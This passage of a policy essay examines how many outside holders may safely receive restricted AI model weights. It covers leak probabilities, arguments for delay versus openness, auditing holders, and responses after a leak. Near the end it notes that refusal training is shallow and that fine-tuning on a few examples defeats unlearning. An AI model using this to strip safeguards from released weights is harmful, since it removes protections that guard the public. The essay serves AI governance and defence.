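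Restricted tiers are still useful under this rule, because a developer that could bear a leak, and so could publish the weights, may have reasons to avoid one, such as keeping a few months' lead over its competitors. The rule mainly excludes models whose release would be a catastrophe. If the developer of such a model accepts only a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and p is 1 in 1,000, it can admit only one holder.

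Other people think a delay is worth having even if it ends in a leak. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues against trying to keep dangerous abilities permanently out of the wrong hands. She would instead make the most of "adaptation buffers". An interview with her, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, describes these as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it, which society can use to prepare. Thinking Machines has a similar plan for widening access in stages. Defenders would first use a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses, vetted safety researchers would examine the weights, and the public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to release the weights.

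Z.AI, a Chinese developer, did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. As Tse and colleagues describe, security partners tested the model in controlled settings before wider access began, and Z.AI published the weights last. (Some of Tse's co-authors work for Z.AI.)

For someone who values delay, the average time the weights stay private is a better measure of success than the chance of a leak. With 1,000 holders and p at 1 in 1,000, the weights have a 63 per cent chance of leaking within a year, but on average they stay private for 7.6 of the 12 months. With 105 holders, the average is 11.4 months. If every month of delay is equally valuable, a tier of 1,000 therefore keeps more than half of the benefit. With 4,000 holders and LLaMA's estimated rate of 1.3 per cent, the average falls to a week, which is how long Meta's weights stayed private.

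Often, though, a defence is useless until it is finished. If software makers need three months to repair the flaws that a model has found, the chance of going three months without a leak matters more than the average time before one. That chance is 78 per cent with 1,000 holders and 97 per cent with 105.

The best objection to the case for delay is that restriction may delay the wrong people. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a state agency or criminal group may be able to steal the weights, imitate the model by training on its answers, or use a comparable foreign one, while a defender with little money can do none of these. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put their protections in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. A theft could end the delay without anyone noticing. The objection is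 strong against a tier made up mostly of academics with no defences to build, but weaker if the recipients maintain software that millions of people use, because their repairs also protect defenders outside the tier.

Advocates of openness would rather have no tier at all. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and 235 companies signed it. The signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. Emad Mostaque explained Stability AI's decision to publish Stable Diffusion by saying that he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity" (quoted by Seger and colleagues). A small tier raises a similar concern about concentrated power, since the developer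 decides who may study its model and can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

Keeping the tier small also means that some research doesn't get done. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals of harmful requests are only because they could study open weights directly. This is a serious problem for the calculation that gave 85 researchers, because it assumed that the developer could tell in advance who would be most valuable. If the developer can't, every applicant has the same expected value, and the best choice is again to admit nobody or everybody.

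Seger and colleagues give the best reply to advocates of openness. Outside researchers often lack the computing power to run the largest models, so publishing the weights adds less research than one might expect. Publishing them may also spread power less than expected, because the original developer can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire the people who made them. To prevent favouritism, they suggest that a body representing several interests, not the developer alone, should decide which researchers get access. The developer would still choose n, the number of holders.

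This reply works best for large models with dangerous abilities. If a model is small enough for a university to run and adds little to what people can already download, a leak would do little harm, and both the advocates' argument and the formula support publishing it.

### Signs that a tier has grown too large

The clearest sign that a tier is too large is that the developer no longer knows how many holders there are, since the calculation depends on that number. Twice a year, the developer could ask each recipient where every copy is and who can open it, and compare the answers with its own download records. It might find, for example, that a laboratory downloaded the weights three times but can account for only two copies.

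Some recipients will stop answering. The lead researcher may have moved, or the project may have ended with the files still on a server. The developer should keep counting these holders, because they may still have the weights. If five of 50 laboratories don't reply to two requests, the developer can no longer oversee 60 of the original 600 holders.

Files may also turn up outside the licence, for instance as a fine-tuned version on a public hub. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over when people upload altered versions. They describe methods for inferring which base model an altered version came from, and a developer could use these to search the hubs. If it finds an altered version of its restricted model, the weights have leaked, even if the uploader thought only the original was restricted.

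Written answers won't reveal copies that a recipient has forgotten or would rather not mention, so the developer should also inspect some laboratories. If ten of the 50 have undeclared copies, visiting ten at random gives a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of those laboratories.

Seger and colleagues also warn that favouritism may emerge when a developer has more requests than it can handle. If the developer starts approving people by the reputation of their university, it is no longer using the vetting process for which it estimated p.

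When these signs appear, the developer should stop admitting people, recount the holders and repeat the calculation. If the risk is now above the tolerance, it can move some recipients to hosted access and ask them to delete their copies. But it can't be sure they do, which is another reason to admit few people at first.

### After a leak

When a file appears online, the developer should first compare it with the original, since criminals also circulate malware under the names of sought-after models. If the file is genuine, the developer should pause all downloads until it knows how the file got out, and read the file's mark if it has one. Takedown requests will at best slow the spread.

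If a leaked model would do only modest harm, the developer might as well open the download to everyone, as Stability AI did with SDXL 0.9. If the model is more dangerous, an official release would still help attackers who hadn't found the leaked copy or didn't trust it. The developer can instead quickly give defenders hosted access and tell them which of the model's abilities to prepare for.

After a leak, reducing harm depends largely on people outside the company. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) look for ways to reduce the harm from an ability that has already spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. If the leaked model is good at finding software flaws, for example, companies can install updates faster and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Tse and colleagues suggest watching public hubs for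 altered versions of the model, and watching similar hosted models for abuse, which may show how people are using the leaked one.

A developer can also build some protection into the weights before giving out the first copy. Refusal training won't last, and attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge have also done poorly. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best unlearning methods. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better because the model never learns it. In the studies they cite, models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning far more strongly and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete because a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

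Filtering the training data reduces the harm a leak would cause, though not its probability, and so allows a larger tier. In the example with 85 researchers, halving the harm from 1,000 to 500 raises the best size to 121. But filtering also removes the dangerous ability from the copies researchers receive, so a laboratory studying how a model handles dangerous biology would have little use for them. The developer might give the filtered model to most of the tier and let those few laboratories use the full model through hosted access.
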